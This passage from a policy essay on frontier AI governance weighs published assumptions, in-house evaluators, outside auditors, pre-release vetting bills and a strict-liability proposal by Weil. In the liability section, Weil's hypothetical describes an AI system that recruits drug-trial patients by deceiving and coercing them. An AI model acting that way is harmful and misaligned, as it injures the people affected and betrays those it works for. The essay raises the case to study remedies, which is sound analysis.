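The easiest remedy is for developers to publish their assumptions. A reader who thinks the estimated chance of catastrophe should be tripled can then change it and see whether the recommendation changes. Publication can improve the work even if the numbers remain rough. Harrington and Morgenstern concluded from case studies that well-done analyses of regulations make agencies' rulemaking more disciplined. Developers would have to withhold some details, such as instructions for defeating safeguards, but could show these to a reviewer with security clearance. Publication doesn't help much if a developer leaves out an unfavourable test, because readers won't know the test exists.

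Independent evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of finding such a test because they can see results as they arrive and hear where staff disagree. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on roughly these terms, but a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Evaluators are more credible if they can publish a disagreement without the company's permission and keep their access afterwards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

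Outside auditors are about to become more common. In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. An audit of internal controls may show only that a company followed its procedures. To test a cost-benefit analysis, auditors would have to examine its estimates and rerun some of the work.

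Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit have a reason to avoid offending those companies. Sexton warns that this could lead auditors to approve companies without proper scrutiny under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have the government license private auditors called independent verification organisations. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fee, so that auditors wouldn't lose business by reporting bad results.

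Checking predictions against later outcomes would help make estimates more accurate as well as more credible, because it would show which ones tend to be wrong and in which direction. Someone other than the original analyst should do this, since agencies have been reluctant to evaluate their own work. A developer could deposit its predictions with an auditor before launch and publish the scores a year later. The company would then face consequences for exaggerating in its last audit, even if it expected to pass the next one.

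### For and against mandatory vetting

None of these remedies stops a developer from releasing a model after a bad assessment. Sexton argues that the government should require a review before every frontier release and block models that fail. He points out that the United States already does this for medicines and nuclear technology, whereas an AI company can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. He wants trusted defenders to get access first, and decisions to be time-limited, reversible and as open as secrecy allows. In his view the government can already block releases in practice, and the choice is whether it does so ad hoc or predictably.

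Sexton considers giving the reviews to either CAISI or private auditors. CAISI could easily use classified information and would answer to the public, but the White House could interfere with it, and government agencies often work more slowly than AI companies. Private auditors might be faster and better protected from politics. However, under the version of the FRONTIER Act that he describes, nobody has to judge before release whether a model is safe enough. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to restrict the model.

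Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues against any such requirement. He wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, while the White House was still considering its June order. He expects that once companies need permission, technical decisions will become political and developers will compete for officials' favour. He also expects delays, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He compares AI models to software and publishing, where American law mostly punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring approval beforehand. He argues that foreign developers would keep releasing open models, which determined attackers could use instead. Castro would spend more on CAISI's voluntary testing and on repairing the insecure systems that attackers exploit.

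The argument about foreign models is strongest for abilities those models already have. A review that holds back an ability nobody else offers can prevent harm until a substitute appears, and that delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it. Castro's comparison with publishing is also weaker for the worst cases, because punishing someone after a pandemic would not undo it. His warning about politics looks stronger after the Fable 5 suspension, although that happened under an officially voluntary system.

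Londoño also opposes drug-style approval, which he expects to bring political interference and capture by industry. But he thinks the improvised system is in some ways worse, because a review system created by Congress would at least have to stay within the powers Congress gave it, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to write clear rules that cover only significant risks. Anthropic likewise said during the suspension that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

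A legal standard would make decisions more predictable, but it wouldn't make the estimates more accurate. Officials may lean towards caution, because people will blame them for approving a model that enables an attack, but few will notice the benefits lost when a safe model is delayed. Requiring officials to publish the benefits of release alongside the harms would make that loss easier to see. Appeals would need to finish within days or weeks, because a company that wins after six months may no longer have a model it can sell.

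As of early December 2026, neither of two bills in Congress on frontier AI had become law. Transformer reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### Liability instead of prior agreement

Under liability, nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous a model is. The developer does its own cost-benefit analysis, decides whether to release the model, and pays for any harm that follows, so it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. A rule that required only reasonable care would encourage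 established safety practices, whereas a developer that pays for all harm has a reason to invent better ones.

The obvious objection is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. In the invented assessment, general release has an expected net loss of $9 billion when the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4%. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so a company worth $500 billion would have an expected payment for the catastrophe of at most $2 billion (0.4% of $500 billion). If it received the $11 billion of benefits that remain after ordinary misuse, it would expect to gain at least $9 billion from the release.

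Weil's answer is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of

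$$0.002 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$2 \text{ billion}$$

Each patient would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the loss. This way, the developer would pay for the risk it took while it still has the money.

A court would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty, and that a jury would know more than the regulators did because it would have seen how the system failed. But a jury may overreact to a frightening failure, or hear experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. Under liability, the argument over the estimate happens later, in a courtroom where both sides can challenge the evidence.

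The sum also works only if a near miss is likely, as Weil acknowledges. If a release carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm but has only a 10% chance of a smaller failure that leads to a lawsuit, a developer facing a $2 billion punitive award would expect to pay just $200 million. The court would have to award $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. Existing law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to award large multiples of ordinary compensation, which in Weil's example is multiplied by 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

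Liability also lets the developer decide whether to release a model based on its own beliefs about the risk, which may be too optimistic. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company that could not get insurance or raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. He accepts that this is partly regulation before release. Requiring insurance also brings back the problem of trust, because the insurer must estimate the risk before release and depends on the developer for much of the evidence.

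Full liability can discourage releases that would benefit society too. Suppose a model would bring $12 billion of benefits, of which the developer receives $4 billion, and cause $6 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $6 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2 billion and withhold the model. Weil would subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others, instead of excusing companies from paying for harm.

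Lawsuits could not address some harms. American courts may be unable to collect damages from foreign developers, and a company may be unable to protect its weights from a hostile state, however much it would owe after a theft. Weil thinks a developer that published its model's weights could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version. But no court would hold that developer responsible if the weights helped foreign companies catch up and the pressure led another American developer to release something carelessly. He therefore thinks open weights may need direct regulation.
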